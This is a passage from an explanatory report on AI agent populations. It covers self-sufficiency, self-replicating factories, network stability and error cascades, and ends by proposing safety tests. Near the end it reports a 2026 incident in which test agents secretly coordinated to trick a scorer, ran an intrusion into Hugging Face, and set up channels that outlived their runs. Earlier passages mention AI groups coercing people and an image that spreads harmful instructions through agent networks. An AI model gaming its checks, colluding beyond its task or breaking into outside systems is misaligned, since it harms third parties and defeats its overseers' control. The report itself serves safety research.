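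Two later thresholds are parity, when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy, when output would rise if the people left. Chess programs have reached supremacy, since a human partner no longer improves their play.

Cotra applies these thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip plants to power stations. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and may conceivably have reached it. It would be hard to tell, because nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could only just manage it.

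Adequacy in AI production would not guarantee survival. In the earlier notation, it requires only that *R* is above zero, whereas a self-sustaining system needs *R* to be at least *L*. Suppose an AI population has 50 million chips that each last five years, and machines working alone can make a million a year. The population loses 10 million chips in the first year and replaces only one million. Its stock shrinks towards five million, the number that a million new chips a year can maintain.

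It might then hold steady, but only if five million chips can run all the robots in the mines, chip plants and power stations. If they cannot, production falls again and the decline continues. An industry that needs many kinds of work at once could therefore have a critical size, even if its AI systems gain nothing from thinking together.

### Lee's case for a longer wait

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about her forecast. Lee, who writes about technology at Understanding AI, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

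Lee's main doubt concerns robot bodies. Humanoid robots can dance, but they struggle to apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that poor control probably limits them more than poor bodies do. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that we lack the sensors to record what human hands feel, and so lack the data to train robots on. Clark, in *Import AI 480*, describes a knitted glove from Meta that records fingertip force and hand position while its wearer handles objects. The glove may reduce this shortage of data, though it does not improve the robot's hand itself.

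Lee also worries about repair. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is of little use, however clever it is. If robots cannot be mended cheaply, then in the long run

robots in working order = robots made per year × working life in years

With 10,000 new robots a year, about 190 are in service at any time if each lasts one week, and 100,000 if each lasts ten years. Repairs make robots last longer, but people or machines have to do the repairs and make the spare parts.

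Lee thinks that even with a good prototype, it would take 10 to 20 years to build the 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots needed to replace people. Cotra suggests extrapolating from robot production if it doubles every year. Starting from 10,000 robots, ten years of doubling would yield a total of about 10 million, and reaching 100 million would take between 13 and 14 years. Her ten-year forecast therefore depends on production growing faster, fewer humanoid robots being enough, or another kind of machine being used. She suggests that highly intelligent AI systems might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this might eventually work but thinks it could take decades. There is no production trend for such machines that could be used to settle this disagreement.

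Lee's next argument concerns tacit knowledge, which workers have but never write down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this work before then, because chips are so profitable, and expects later systems to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by trial and error. Her argument about profit is convincing for chip plants but, as Collier points out, less so for the thousands of companies that supply them. For the suppliers' work, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots.

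Lee's favourite precedent is Starship, whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements six years before the debate. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that low profit margins are part of the reason, which makes the case a poor guide to chip-making. His account of how companies automate is more persuasive. It is often cheapest to have a specialised machine do 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Competition rewards lower costs, but replacing the last worker may save very little, so a company could automate almost everything and still stop working as soon as its people died.

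### How many people would still be needed

Because full self-sufficiency would come late, Cotra also proposes weaker milestones, based on how many people a given AI population still needs and whether they must be experts or could be unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces who follow the AI's directions. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people.

Lee thinks AI could direct such workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, but that it would need tens of millions of them. Cotra suggests a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. They differ partly because Lee gives more weight to distance. Suppose robots do 99% of the work at 200,000 mines, power lines and factories, each of which would otherwise need one full-time worker. The remaining work adds up to 2,000 full-time jobs, but if every site needs someone on the spot when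 a machine jams, the system needs 200,000 people.

The number of people an AI population needs matters for safety because, once it falls to thousands or hundreds, the AIs might get by with a small group that they had coerced or that helped them willingly. Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI production chain, count the people it needs, and track that number over time. Lee would track how many humanoid robots companies make, what they cost, and how easily they can be repaired. He regards these robots as the best early sign because only a machine that can do many different jobs is likely to take over the last 1%.

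### Von Neumann's sea of parts

Since the 1940s, engineers have studied the similar problem of machines that build machines. Besides his automata on a grid, von Neumann described a physical self-reproducing machine that floats in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together until it has built a duplicate. It then copies its tape into the duplicate and switches it on.

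This solves the logic of reproduction but leaves out most of the work, because it assumes the parts are supplied. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) gives an extreme case, a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. The important measure is closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a machine system can make.

Closure is hard to achieve because each machine that fills a gap has parts of its own. Suppose that a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and that making each kind adds, on average, *m* new kinds to the list. Those additions need further additions, so the full list contains

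1,000 × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = 1,000/(1 − *m*)

kinds of part. If *m* is 0.5, the list ends at 2,000, and if *m* is 0.9, at 10,000. If *m* is 1 or more, it never ends. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who give this condition, point out that industry on Earth already meets it, since the world's machines, with people running them, do make all the world's machines. They add that nobody knows the minimum size of a machine economy that could support itself.

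### NASA's lunar factory

Freitas and Zachary took part in a 1980 NASA summer study that designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon. A 100-tonne "seed" would land, unpack itself over a year, and then make 100 tonnes of its own components every year. Robots would dig up lunar soil and melt some of it into paving for the factory floor. One part of the factory would extract chemical elements from the soil, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts. A canopy of solar cells would power the factory.

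The design has to achieve closure in matter, energy and information, which means the factory must find and shape its own materials, power itself, and control its own work. It must also make every part quickly enough and in large enough numbers. *Are self replicating machines feasible* extends this requirement to the tools that make the parts.

For materials alone, Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every element it needed. The rarest element relative to demand sets the amount:

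| Mix of elements in the product | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of product, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything US industry used | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average US consumption, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough for more than 90% closure. Nearly all the digging is for the last few per cent, so a designer can avoid much of it by not using rare elements. These figures cover only the supply of elements, not whether the factory could turn them into working computer chips, which is a harder question.

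Because the last few per cent are so expensive, Freitas and Zachary suggest that importing them may be better. These imports, which they call "vitamin parts", are light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics and ball bearings. Earlier studies had estimated 90 to 96% closure for space factories that made other products but not copies of themselves.

### What the last 4% does to growth

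A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure needs 4 tonnes of imports for each copy. If 4 tonnes arrive every year, it can add one copy a year. The next year there are two factories, but still only enough imports for one copy. However many factories exist, the total grows by one a year, so growth is steady and not exponential. In general,

copies per year ≤ imports per year / [mass of a factory × (1 − closure)]

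The table starts from one factory and assumes that each factory could make one copy a year if it had the imports, and that none wears out.

| Closure | Imports needed per copy | Most copies per year with 4 tonnes of imports | Factories after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 tonnes | 0.2 | 3 |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 0.4 | 5 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 1 | 11 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 4 | 36 |
| 100% | None | No limit from imports | 1,024 |

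Raising closure from 80% to 99% adds 33 factories, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds almost a thousand. For factories with 96% closure to keep doubling, imports would have to double every year too, reaching 2,048 tonnes in the tenth year.

Wear makes the limit tighter. If each factory lasts 20 years, then once there are 20, one wears out each year and that year's imports only replace it. If deliveries stop, the factories can keep running for a while, but the last one will wear out within 20 years unless they can salvage enough old parts. At 96% closure, the factories still need imports to survive.

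A factory with full closure makes everything itself, so it needs more kinds of machine and, as *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) notes, would be heavier. Even if each took ten years to copy itself, such factories would eventually outnumber the kind that relies on 4 tonnes of imports a year. Ignoring wear, there would be 64 of them after 60 years, compared with 61 of the kind that relies on imports.

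Human labour could limit an AI population on Earth in the same way. If people have to do 1% of the work, the total work done can never exceed a hundred times what the available people can do, and it falls to zero if there are no people.

### Building up in generations

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes reaching closure gradually. The first shipment to the Moon weighs about 7.7 tonnes and cannot copy itself. It includes diggers, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people control from Earth. The second generation, which this equipment builds from poor alloys, is 2.5 times as heavy and in some ways more primitive. Later generations improve, much as industry on Earth did after the 1700s, except that this time engineers already know how to make everything.

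The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 95%, 99% and finally 100% in the sixth. If the lunar industry never made its own chips, the mass of chips it had to import would grow exponentially along with it, as in the factory example.

In their slower scenario, 12 tonnes launched from Earth grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 robots. In the faster one, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. Clark estimates that SpaceX's Starship rocket could deliver the initial 12 to 41 tonnes for USD 1.5 billion to 4.2 billion at list prices.

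The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough. If solar power is available 40% of the time instead of 70%, growth falls by more than a factor of ten. The 3D printers then on the market were so slow that each generation of machines might have needed ten years to build the next, instead of the planned two. The launch costs also exclude developing the machines and paying the people who control them.

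Controlling the robots now looks like a smaller obstacle than it did in 2016. Metzger and colleagues thought lunar robots would need to learn about as well as a mouse, and Clark judges that AI has passed that level. But nobody has yet built the chain of machines that would make chips from lunar soil.

Current commercial plans leave that step out. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX intends to make AI satellites from lunar materials but ship the chips from Earth. Musk told investors in August that robots would do most of the work in these factories and that this would happen "faster than you think". *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac) notes that his timelines don't always hold up. Even if the plan succeeds, chip shipments will limit how many satellites the factories can make.

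### One controller or many agents

All these designs need many machines, since a digger, for example, cannot refine metal. Repair alone seems to need at least two bodies, or two halves of one body, because a robot with one arm cannot replace that arm. Freitas and Zachary describe such a scheme by Richard Laing, in which a machine has two parts that can each inspect and rebuild the other.

Metzger and colleagues avoid calling their lunar industry a "self-replicator" because no single machine or fixed set of machines in it copies itself. One laboratory might make all the chips and send them to sites across the Moon. They compare this to an ecology, in which each species reproduces but needs many others to survive.

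But a factory with many machines can still be a single agent. In NASA's design, a central computer plans production, schedules repairs and sends instructions to smaller computers in each part of the factory. If those smaller computers only carry out instructions, the whole factory is one agent, and adding a digger enlarges that agent without creating another.

Cutting the link between a machine and the controller would show whether the machine is a separate agent or part of the controller. If a digger stops, or only finishes its programmed task, it was part of the controller. If it has its own memory and keeps planning and acting towards a goal, it is a separate agent, and the factory contains a population. This is true even if the digger runs the same model as the controller, just as the ten Claude agents in one simulated town were separate agents despite sharing a model.

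Which arrangement works may depend on how far the machines are from their controller. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and Metzger and colleagues think that people on Earth could guide even delicate work there. On Pluto, where an answer from Earth takes many hours, robots would have to deal with surprises themselves. On Earth the delay is a fraction of a second, so a single controller could in principle direct machines on every continent, if it had enough computing power. An AI system that maintained its own hardware would need an industry of different machines, but nothing in these designs requires a second AI agent.

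## Checking whether dependence makes a population fragile

A system that needs many machines or many agents may stop when any one of them does. Suppose that an agent needs five services (a model, a server, a payment platform, a database and a search tool), and that each works 99% of the time. If they fail independently, all five work at once for

0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1%

of the time, so the agent loses about 18 days a year. Now give it an independent spare for each service. A service and its spare both fail only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the time. The agent then runs 0.9999⁵, or 99.95%, of the time and loses about four hours a year.

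Spares help much less if they share a weakness. If every service relies on one model supplier that is up 99% of the time, the agent cannot run for more than 99% of the time, however many spares it has. Even partial sharing matters. If two suppliers each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of this downtime comes from a data centre they both rent, they fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as independent suppliers would.

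A population is a monoculture if its members share a model or supplier and so tend to fail together. If 100 agents use one supplier that is up 99% of the time, an average of 99 are running, the same as if each agent had its own equally reliable supplier. But with one supplier, all 100 agents stop together 1% of the time, while with separate suppliers, more than five are down at once less than 0.1% of the time. This matters if agents restart one another, because if they all stop at once, none is left to restart the others.

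### Outages at the main suppliers

On 23 November 2026, Claude models from Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 returned more errors than usual for 1 hour 18 minutes (IsAIDownNow, *Claude problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026). Two days later, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex had problems for 4 hours 24 minutes (IsAIDownNow, *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026*, 2026). An agent that could switch between the two companies' models could probably have worked through both incidents, but switching only between Claude models would have given it little protection from the first, because they all had the same problem.

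Switching between companies doesn't always work either. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had problems at the same time. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) notes that single outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI reported a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which suggests that other companies relied on the same site, but nobody has confirmed a common cause.

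The coding tool Cursor uses models from several suppliers and still failed that day. According to IBTimes' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, Cursor blamed problems at Grok and Claude. Having several suppliers protects a tool only if one can replace another. If some of its functions need Claude and others need Grok, an outage at either one can disable part of the tool.

The overlap could have been chance. If three suppliers each had independent one-hour outages and were down 1% of the time, all three would be down together about once every 38 years. Real outages may cluster at busy times of day, which would make a coincidence more likely, but 38 years is long enough to make a shared cause worth looking for.

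Switching suppliers can also cause failures. Suppose three suppliers have equal capacity and each normally runs at 60% of it. If one fails and its customers split equally between the other two, those two rise to 90%. If all three had started at 70%, the remaining two would need 105% of capacity and might fail as well. There is no evidence that this happened in September, but agents switch automatically and could move their demand faster than people do.

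### May's stability condition

A population may also be fragile if small disturbances grow as its members react to one another. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May used a model to work out when this should happen. Many ecologists then believed that ecosystems were complex because complexity made them stable. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes his model as partly a polemic against that belief.

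May considered *n* species whose numbers are in balance. After a disturbance, each would return to its usual level at a rate *d* if the others did not react, which is its self-regulation. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, the share of possible links that exist. The effects are random, equally likely to help or harm, with a typical strength *σ*. When *n* is large, the balance is almost certainly stable if

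*σ*√(*nC*) < *d*

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is larger than *d*.

The square root appears because each species is subject to about *nC* effects, and the helpful ones partly cancel the harmful ones. For the same reason, the combined earnings of ten independent agents varied only about three times as much as one agent's.

If links have a strength of 0.3 and connect 10% of pairs, a population of 100 has a value of 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95. This is below the self-regulation of 1, so the population is stable. With 200 members, the value rises to 0.3 × √20, or about 1.34, and the population is unstable. It crosses the threshold at about 111 members, even though no individual member is less reliable. Halving the share of linked pairs or making each link about 30% weaker would keep the larger population stable.

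Instability here means the population moves away from its balance after even a tiny disturbance. It may then lose members or settle into a different balance.

### How ecologists answered May

Large ecosystems do exist, so ecologists asked which of May's assumptions they break. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) lists several answers. Interactions can be correlated, species can form separate modules, the strength of an effect can depend on how many individuals there are, and three or more species can interact at once.

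May had pointed out that modules can make a community more stable. In earlier computer experiments, random communities of 12 species with 15% of possible links were almost never stable. When the same number of links joined species only within three groups of four, 35% of the communities were stable.

Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, studied correlations. In May's model, the effect of species A on species B tells us nothing about the effect of B on A. Between a predator and its prey, however, one effect is always helpful and the other harmful, while mutualists help each other. Their conditions give these approximate limits when self-regulation is 1 and 10% of pairs interact:

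| Kind of interaction | Largest stable population at strength 0.3 | At strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 840 | 7,570 |
| Random, as in May's model | 111 | 1,000 |
| Each pair either helps or harms each other | 41 | 370 |
| All pairs help each other | 42 | 126 |

It may seem odd that mutual help is more destabilising than predation, but two species are enough to show why. Let *x* and *y* be the distances of their numbers from the usual level, and suppose that

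d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *ay*  and  d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + *bx*

Disturbances then change at the rates −1 ± √(*ab*). If the species help each other, with *a* = *b* = 1.2, one of these rates is 0.2, so a disturbance grows. A fall in one species causes a fall in the other, which pulls the first down further. If *y* preys on *x*, with *a* = −1.2 and *b* = 1.2, the square root is imaginary, so the populations oscillate while the disturbance dies away. A fall in prey reduces the number of predators, which lets the prey recover.

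Mutual help has a second disadvantage in large groups. Helpful effects all have the same sign, so they add up instead of partly cancelling, and their total grows in proportion to the number of partners rather than its square root. Weakening the links from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore raises the limit ninefold in May's model but only threefold for mutualists. The strong Allee effect is an example of the same feedback, because a group just below its critical size loses members as a result of having already lost some.

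Structure does not always make a network more stable. Allesina and Tang also simulated networks with 25% of possible links, an interaction strength of 0.2 and self-regulation of 1. Random predator-prey networks stayed stable up to 482 species, but those arranged like a realistic food web stayed stable only up to 202. For mutualists, the limit fell from 23 species to 20 when the specialists' partners were a subset of the generalists' partners, as they often are in nature. These comparisons do not show that real food webs are less stable than random ones, because they kept the average interaction strength the same, whereas real generalists usually have weaker links.

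Hubs also make a network less stable. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives a version of May's condition in which unevenness in the number of links reduces stability in the same way as extra links. *Complex systems in Ecology* (2022) emphasises that sparse links make a network more stable, whatever the kind of interaction.

### How well AI networks fit

People who design a network of AI agents link them because one agent's work is useful to another, rather than at random, so many links are likely to resemble mutual help more than predation. The networks also have hubs. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, which makes those models critical points in the network (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation). Both features may make a real network of agents less stable than May's random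 network.

But designers can also choose the amount of self-regulation. Spending caps, limits on how often an agent may call a service, and automatic pauses all damp disturbances, and designers, unlike species, can tighten these controls as the population grows.

The condition also applies only to small disturbances around a steady state. An outage that stops every agent is not small, and a fast-growing population may never have been in a steady state. We therefore can't use the condition to calculate a safe number of agents. To estimate its terms, researchers would have to disturb one agent and measure how a specific quantity, such as workload or error rate, changes in the others.

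May's instability also requires loops. In a workflow where each agent passes its work forward and never gets it back, a disturbance may grow along the way, but it stops at the end because it can't return to an earlier agent. Agents that trade, debate or share a memory do form loops.

Hammond and colleagues use the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010 as an example of such a loop. Stocks lost about USD 1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Researchers later concluded that automated traders did not start the crash but made it worse by reacting to one another faster than people could step in. A temporary trading halt gave prices time to recover, so the market did regulate itself in a sense, though the halt came from outside the traders.

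Hammond and colleagues also describe research in which chaotic behaviour becomes normal as the number of learning agents rises, which agrees with May's result. That research used simple learning programs in small games, and as of early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in leading AI systems.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

An agent that keeps running can still harm the agents that depend on it by passing on a mistake. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes a chain of agents by its amplification factor, which is the severity of the errors at the end of the chain divided by their severity at the beginning. If each agent made an error 20% worse, ten agents would multiply its severity by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. If each agent instead reduced the severity by 20%, about a tenth would remain. Dependence on other agents is therefore helpful if they correct the errors they receive,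 and harmful if they make those errors worse.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how an error affects each agent. They ran the same task with and without an inserted error, and had another model score how much each agent's input and output changed. They used these scores to predict how strongly the error would affect the final answer in six kinds of workflow, including chains, debates and votes. The predicted ranking of conditions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. A method that didn't measure individual agents reached 0.47.

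They then gave retrieved evidence to the agent that their model identified as the weak point. Compared with a system with no retrieval, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points and token use rose by 16%. Some of that gain in accuracy may come from the evidence rather than from the choice of which agent received it. Still, the result suggests that a developer can make a group less fragile without changing every agent. All the workflows had a fixed length, so the predictions may not apply to agents that interact indefinitely.

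Errors spread more easily when an agent hears them several times. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), the researchers planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In their model, if each of *k* neighbours repeats the statement and each repetition convinces the agent with probability *s*, the agent adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

With *s* at 20%, one neighbour convinces the agent 20% of the time and five convince it 67% of the time. The agent treats the five as separate evidence, even though they all got the statement from the same source.

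Something similar happens in the AI Village, whose agents run on models from different companies. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes how these agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. The charity sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as a sign of approval, repeated it in later messages, and eventually told people that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million people. Another time, they spent a day looking for a document that had never existed, and when humans told them so, they took it as gaslighting.

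We can't tell from these anecdotes, which come from one observer, how often such errors spread, but they show that a mix of models is not enough to stop them.

Information can also be lost without anyone inserting a mistake. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then used it to answer factual questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining facts each time. Current agents that try to preserve facts should lose fewer, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and rewriting an article to be funny or to suit teenagers may involve leaving out details on purpose.

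Deliberate attacks can spread much faster. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gu and others in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubled at each step, for example, it would pass a million in 20 steps. The image has to work on every agent it reaches, so a population that shares one model is an easier target.

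### Memetic drift

Agents can also come to agree on something for no good reason. Tanaka studied this with a naming game in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026). Agents repeatedly meet in random pairs, and one tells the other its name for an object. No name is correct, and agents earn no reward. But each agent learns from the names it hears, so one agent's arbitrary choice becomes evidence for the agent that hears it, and the population usually ends up with one name. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift.

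Now suppose that the agents have a slight bias towards one of two names, which multiplies its odds by e*ʰ* whenever an agent speaks. If a listener moves a fraction *α* of the way towards what it hears, and each message contains *m* names, the favoured name wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + exp(−*mNh*/*α*))

where *N* is the number of agents. For example, take a bias of 1% (*h* = 0.01), one name per message and *α* = 0.5:

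| Number of agents | Chance that the favoured name wins |
|---|---|
| 8 | 54% |
| 50 | 73% |
| 200 | 98% |
| 800 | More than 99.9999% |

The result is close to random in a small population, but in a large one, a bias too weak to notice in any single agent decides it almost every time. Tanaka saw the same pattern with GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". Groups of eight agents settled on different names in different runs, but groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

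Larger populations also took longer to agree. With both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the total number of conversations needed rose roughly with the square of the number of agents. If that holds up to 800 agents, each agent at that size would need about a hundred times as many conversations as an agent in a group of eight.

Adding agents therefore does not average out a bias they share. If the bias were towards an unsafe shortcut instead of a name for an animal, a large population might reliably adopt the shortcut even though each agent alone barely preferred it. Agreement among the agents would not be evidence that they had reasoned well.

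This goes well beyond what Tanaka tested. Real tasks usually have better and worse answers, and outside feedback could correct a shared mistake. Real agents also don't meet in random pairs. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studies how a network's shape and its agents' memory affect whether the agents agree on one convention or split into groups with different ones.

### When diversity helps

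The usual remedy for a monoculture is to mix models and suppliers. Whether this makes a population less fragile depends on whether it can do without some of its members. Suppose that an attack has a 10% chance of working on any given model, independently of the others, and compare a population that uses one model with one divided equally among four:

| | One model | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of agents affected | 10% | 10% |
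| Chance that every agent is affected | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance that at least some agents are affected | 10% | 34% |

If dependence is facultative, so that the agents can replace one another, the second row matters most, and diversity makes a total failure a thousand times less likely. If dependence is obligate, as in a chain where every model has an essential job, the third row matters most, and diversity makes failure more than three times as likely.

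The assumption of independence in this example is also optimistic. Hammond and colleagues point out that different companies train their models on much of the same data, and sometimes on one another's output, so an attack that works on one model may be more likely to work on the others.

Mixing models can also bring in bad conduct. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a cooperation game over several generations and passed on successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, groups of GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and groups of Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60% of the time. Adding members from a less cooperative group to a cooperative one would therefore be a risk. Mixing can also improve conduct, as in the mixed town in Emergence World, where Grok agents broke far fewer rules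 than they did among themselves.

Variety also takes money and effort. Four models form six pairs and ten form 45, and a developer who updates one model may have to check how it works with all the others. Copies of a single model may predict one another and cooperate more easily, though Hammond and colleagues treat this as an open question and note that the same ability could help agents collude.

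The easiest way to add diversity is therefore to have a spare for the same job, such as a second supplier that an agent can switch to. This avoids a single point of failure without making any job depend on a particular model.

A diverse population also has to be large enough to survive losing some of its members. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the critical size was 463. If 600 agents were divided equally among four models and one model failed permanently, 450 would be left, and the population would be expected to keep shrinking. A population of 700 would have 525 left and could recover.

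## Testing populations for safety before they are deployed

A population that can survive losing some of its members is also harder to stop if it starts doing harm. Developers usually test a single agent or a small group for harmful behaviour before they release a model. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how much these tests can miss.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI says it intends most of its agents to stay isolated from one another during training and testing, and lets them work together only in some cases. On 7 July it resumed a security test with tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. It intended each agent to work alone and offline.

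Some of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them found that it could leave messages in a software service that all the agents used, and it asked for help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents got into part of its live systems and copied four private code repositories.

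The agents mainly wanted to know how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. They believed it would check their records and fail them for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. If that is right, the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting answers they had already worked out in another way.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice the problem. Its August technical report describes an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board in an earlier run of the same test. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it went down, and rebuilding it erased the board. A new board appeared the day after testing resumed. The research model behind most of the activity had trained while agents were using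 a board, so it had probably learned to look for one.

These agents were not self-sustaining, since they ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense. The group on the board grew because agents that were already running found it and joined. Crawley and Tanaka count such recruits as additions, so by their definition a population can grow quickly without any agent copying itself.

The group also did things that a lone agent could not. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would tell the others something about the scorer. A few set up ways to send information back after their own runs had ended, which is useful only if other agents are still there to receive it. METR thinks that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of the group's results. But the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking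 for, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they used AI agents for most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

### Why a small test can look safe

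OpenAI thought it was running tens of thousands of separate agents, but many could reach one another through a shared service. For safety purposes, the size of a population is the number of agents that can affect one another, whether or not anyone meant them to.

Rare events also become more likely as the number of agents grows. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start a message board. A test of 16 agents has a 1.6% chance of including such an agent, while a deployment of 10,000 is almost certain to include one. One can be enough, because the others only have to find the board.

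Agents may also act differently once they hear from others. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Testing one of these agents alone would not have shown how it would respond to several hundred others. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026, written with Harry Law) likewise argues that building well-behaved models one at a time is not enough once agents collaborate.

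Finally, a group may become more capable as it grows. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents would die out but 500 would multiply. Errors that cascade from agent to agent may also do more damage in a larger group.

### Population pacing and ecological red teaming

Crawley and Tanaka propose two procedures. In ecological red teaming, testers try to find out whether a population of agents can grow. In other red teaming of groups, testers keep the number of agents fixed and look for problems such as collusion or sabotage. In population pacing, a developer raises the number of agents gradually and measures what changes before adding more.

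At each population size, the testers measure the success rate, the additions per success and the losses, which are the three quantities in the growth equation. Comparing success rates across sizes shows how ability changes with the number of agents. Additions and losses depend largely on the surroundings, such as how many agents the acquired computers can run and how quickly defenders find and stop the agents. The testers use all three measurements to estimate the critical population size, and the developer keeps its deployments below that size.

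Developers need to estimate the critical population size again for each new AI model, because it depends on how often a single agent succeeds. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, with the example's other numbers unchanged, the critical size is about 440 if a single agent succeeds 1% of the time, about 136 at 5%, and 29 at 10%. A developer that had safely run 200 copies of an AI model with a 1% success rate would be above the threshold with 200 copies of one that succeeds 5% of the time.

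The same model can also change during training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the incident, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Results from a test early in that run would have been out of date by the end.

Populations that keep learning after release need repeated tests because their behaviour can change after each one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, simulated tiny controllers that steered a body towards food and lasted longer when they stayed near it. Mutated copies of the surviving controllers replaced those that expired. In one world, the population evolved a constant backward push that kept the body near the food, instead of learning to steer by its sensors. The designer had not expected this. In another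 world, Shkolnikov later swapped the left and right food sensors. A population that could still adapt learned the new arrangement, while a frozen one steered the wrong way. The controllers had at most twenty parameters and could not reason, so the study shows only that a population's behaviour can change after testing, not how fast this would happen with AI agents.

### A test plan

Crawley and Tanaka do not specify the steps of a test, but one could look like this:

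1. Run groups of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents in a sealed network of simulated machines, 30 times at each size, with the same tools and budget per agent.
2. Repeat the groups of four or more with a fixed mix of models in place of copies of one model.
3. Repeat both series with one supply removed at a time: messages between agents, help from people, outside information, or extra computing power.
4. Count every addition and loss, and record how each happened.
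5. Stop increasing the size as soon as the results no longer rule out growth.

The third step shows what a population needs. If groups of 64 succeed less often without messages, collaboration is helping them. If they cannot grow without outside information, controlling access to it should contain them, at least under the conditions of the test.

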